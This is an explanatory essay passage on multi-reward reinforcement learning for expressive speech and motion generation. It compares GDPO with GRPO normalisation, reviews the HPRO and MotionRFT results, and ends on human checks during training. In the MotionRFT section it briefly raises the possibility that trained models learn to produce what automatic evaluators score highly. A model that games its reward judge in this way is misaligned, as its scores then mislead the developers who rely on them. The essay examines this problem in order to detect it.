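GRPO adds the two scores, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The outputs end up in the same order as if they were scored on expressiveness alone, and training reinforces A. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music notation into programs, notes more generally that when developers add rewards before normalising them, the rewards with the largest variance can dominate, even if the weights were meant to prevent this.

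Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) reverses the order. For reward $k$ and output $i$, it computes

$$A_{k,i}=\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad A_i=\sum_k w_k A_{k,i},\qquad \hat{A}_i=\frac{A_i-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. For A, expressiveness gives $(9-5)/2.55=1.57$ and appropriateness gives $(0.3-0.6)/0.187=-1.60$, so the two nearly cancel. The last step normalises again over all the groups in a training batch ($\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). It keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and it doesn't change the ranking within a group, so the table leaves it out. Without this step, some of the NVIDIA team's runs failed to converge.

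A developer could instead rescale both scores to 0–1 by hand, and GRPO would then favour B. But scores with the same range can still have different spreads, and the spreads change as the model trains. GDPO adjusts to the spreads in every group.

The NVIDIA team's own argument for GDPO is that it keeps information GRPO loses. If two outputs are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards and one output fails both, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −1 and 1 whether the other output passes one or both. GDPO gives −1 and 1 if the other output passes one, and −2 and 2 if it passes both. (The paper reports 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because it computes the standard deviation slightly differently.) Within each reward, however, GDPO discards the size of the difference just as GRPO does.

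The team tested the method on using software tools, maths and programming. In the tool task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and used the required format 80.7 per cent of the time, against 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. When the team kept GRPO but dropped the division by the standard deviation, as the *TTS-1* developers did, the model never learned the format. GDPO's gains were less uniform in programming. With three rewards, its code passed about as many tests as GRPO's but crashed less often.

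Every reward in these experiments came from rules that a program can check, with no human ratings. Other developers have since applied the algorithm to less certain scores. *APE* (2026), which rewrites prompts for image generators, uses it with scores from a vision-language model, and Jin and colleagues use it for their listener's face.

### What normalisation doesn't fix

Dividing each reward by its spread makes a point of appropriateness worth less in the groups where appropriateness varies most. For example, suppose both scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and two new outputs, C and D, join A and B in place of the other two. C and D both score 0.6 for expressiveness, but C is completely inappropriate (0) and D fits perfectly (1). A plain sum ranks D first and A third. GDPO gives A an advantage of 1.10, D 0.87 and B −0.31, so A, the tactless output, now receives the strongest reinforcement.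 Groups like this are most likely in delicate situations, where some reactions are perfect and others are terrible.

GDPO also takes no account of context beyond what the rewards measure. A bonus for broad grins still rewards grins at funerals after normalisation, and normalisation may even weaken the protection that low variance provides. In the earlier model of intensity, a reward of $w$ per unit shifted reactions by $wv/\beta$, so reactions to bad news stayed mostly restrained if their variance $v$ was small. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{v}$, changes the shift to $w\sqrt{v}/\beta$. With the same variances as before (0.05 after good news and 0.005 after bad) and a weight that still shifts reactions to good news by 0.5, the shift after bad news rises from 0.05 to 0.16. GRPO has the same effect when expressiveness is the only reward.

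A noisy judge causes a further problem, because GDPO magnifies trivial differences in each reward separately, whereas GRPO magnifies them only in the combined reward. If four equally appropriate outputs happen to score 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, GDPO gives those differences as much weight as real differences in expressiveness. They would hardly matter if the two rewards were on similar scales and simply added together. One remedy is to enlarge the constant that *Decomposer* adds to each reward's standard deviation. Setting it to 0.05 would shrink the largest advantage in this example from 1.41 to 0.18. These three objections follow from the formula, but how much they matter in practice depends on the model and the judge.

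### Separate rewards for words and emotion

*HPRO* traces the loss of intelligibility in strongly emotional speech partly to rewards that act on a single representation of speech that mixes words and emotion. Its developers trained a codec, a network that converts speech into compact codes and back, to produce separate codes for content and style. The training requires that the words can be transcribed from the content codes and the emotion predicted from the style codes.

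The reward is a weighted sum, with terms added in three stages. The first stage rewards each short frame of speech for matching the codes of the recorded performance. The second adds rewards for transcription accuracy and for how pleasant, aroused and dominant each word sounds. The third adds a reward for the emotion of the whole sentence, with a weight of 0.5 compared with 5 for transcription. The emotion rewards measure agreement with the recording, so a reading that is angrier than the original scores lower.

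| Version | Word errors | Emotional match, sentence | Emotional match, word by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.42% | 0.641 | 0.297 |
| Without the content rewards | 13.61% | 0.584 | 0.285 |
| Without the emotion rewards | 3.80% | 0.637 | 0.295 |
| Without the frame rewards and word-level emotion | 4.35% | 0.662 | 0.315 |
| All rewards | 4.02% | 0.672 | 0.339 |

Removing the content rewards more than tripled the word errors and also weakened the emotional match, to below the level of imitation alone. The paper presents the increase in word errors as evidence of a trade-off between emotion and intelligibility, but the model got worse at both. Removing the emotion rewards led to a milder trade-off, with slightly fewer word errors but a weaker emotional match.

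All the reward-trained versions used the codec with separate codes, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the separation itself contributed. The training schedule may also have affected the results, because the reduced versions trained on all their rewards from the start, while the full system's figures are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for training in stages.

Eighteen people then rated 90 utterances for naturalness and for how well the emotion suited the words. The second rating is close to appropriateness, but the only context it covers is the sentence itself. For emotional fit, HPRO averaged 3.65 out of 5, CosyVoice2 (the model it builds on) 3.53, and IndexTTS2 3.69. For naturalness, the averages were 4.17, 4.09 and 4.03, in the same order. If the reported standard deviations describe differences between the 18 raters, each average has a standard error of up to 0.1,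 so these gaps could easily be chance. HPRO's developers consider IndexTTS2's emotion too intense and stereotyped, yet listeners rated its fit slightly higher than HPRO's. Listeners did not rate the reduced versions, so it is unknown whether they would notice the effect of any single reward.

### Four rewards for body movement

Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *MotionRFT*, trained models that turn a written description, such as a man marching like a soldier, into full-body movement. Their reward combines four scores:

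$$R=R_{\text{text}}(x,y)+0.002\,R_{\text{pref}}(y)+0.002\,R_{\text{real}}(y)+R_{\text{ref}}(y,y_{\text{rec}})$$

$R_{\text{text}}$ measures how well the motion $y$ matches the description $x$. $R_{\text{pref}}$ comes from a judge trained on people's choices between motions, and $R_{\text{real}}$ comes from a detector of generated motion. $R_{\text{ref}}$ compares an internal code of the motion with that of the reference recording, $y_{\text{rec}}$. Tan and colleagues include $R_{\text{ref}}$ to keep the model near its original training data. It therefore penalises departures from real behaviour, but only relative to a single recording.

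The preference judge doesn't receive the description, so its score can't measure whether a motion matches the description. The score has a weight of 0.002, but its effect also depends on the score's scale. A 100-point difference in score changes the total reward by 0.2. GDPO's normalisation would not apply directly, because the training follows the reward's gradient and doesn't compare outputs in groups.

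| Version | Fréchet distance | Matched to the right description | Jitter | Amount of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded motion | 0.002 | 51.1% | 0.0219 | 0.0452 |
| Before reward training | 0.450 | 50.4% | 0.0101 | 0.0341 |
| Reward for matching the text only | 0.194 | 56.8% | 0.0127 | 0.0317 |
| Four rewards | 0.137 | 57.7% | 0.0085 | 0.0357 |

With the text reward alone, the model generated less movement than before. With four rewards it generated more, though still less than real people show. The comparison seems to favor combining rewards, but the extra rewards may not explain the whole increase, because the four-reward version also used a new text-matching judge and a different training schedule.

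The table also shows that a metric can mislead. Tan and colleagues count less jitter as better, but recorded motion has at least 1.7 times as much jitter as any model's output, so the four-reward version became less like real motion on this measure. An automatic evaluator also scored both trained versions above the recordings for matching the description. Either their motions match descriptions more plainly than people's do, or the models have learned to produce what such evaluators score highly.

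In the paper's main comparison, which scored unfinished motion slightly differently, variety across the whole test set hardly changed (9.63 before training and 9.61 after), but variety among motions for the same description fell from 2.27 to 1.64. Tan and colleagues attribute this drop to closer agreement with the text. Since many motions can fit one description, the drop would be a loss if the missing motions fit just as well.

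In the user study, five people judged each motion for 100 descriptions. Participants preferred the version trained on the text reward to the original model for its match to the text, realism and coherence over time. The study didn't include the four-reward version, so the evidence for combining the rewards comes only from automatic measures.

### Checks during training

Whichever design a developer picks, human raters have to check that output still improves as the reward rises. They should be people whose answers did not train the judge, and they should assess whether the output fits its context. If they answer the same questions used to set the reward, a shared bias can go unnoticed, as may have happened in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o. Testing on situations not used in training also helps.

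Averages can hide serious failures. In the maths experiment in *GDPO*, the model trained with GRPO kept a nearly perfect average length score, even though the longest response in each batch grew sharply after about 400 steps. MotionRFT divides its results for one large model into six categories, such as sport and social interaction, with gains of 0.15 to 0.59 percentage points as scored by a vision-language model. But an improvement in "social interaction" could combine better reactions at parties with worse ones at funerals. To detect excessive expressiveness, a developer would need categories based on how strong a reaction the situation calls for.

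Mismatched pairs can show whether the model still responds to the context or is just becoming livelier overall. The GENEA organisers have tested such pairs for comparing finished systems, so using them to decide when to stop training extends that work.

The stopping rule has to allow for noise. If a developer runs ten independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. A developer who saves a copy of the model at every check can wait for two bad results in a row before stopping and still recover the best version. Situations that call for restraint need their own limit. In the example with good and bad news, stopping when the average fit is best would let the misfit after bad news grow from 0.01 to 0.09.

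New raters should then evaluate the chosen copy, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If ten copies are equally good and each mean rating has a standard error of 0.1, the highest rating will be about 0.15 points too high on average.
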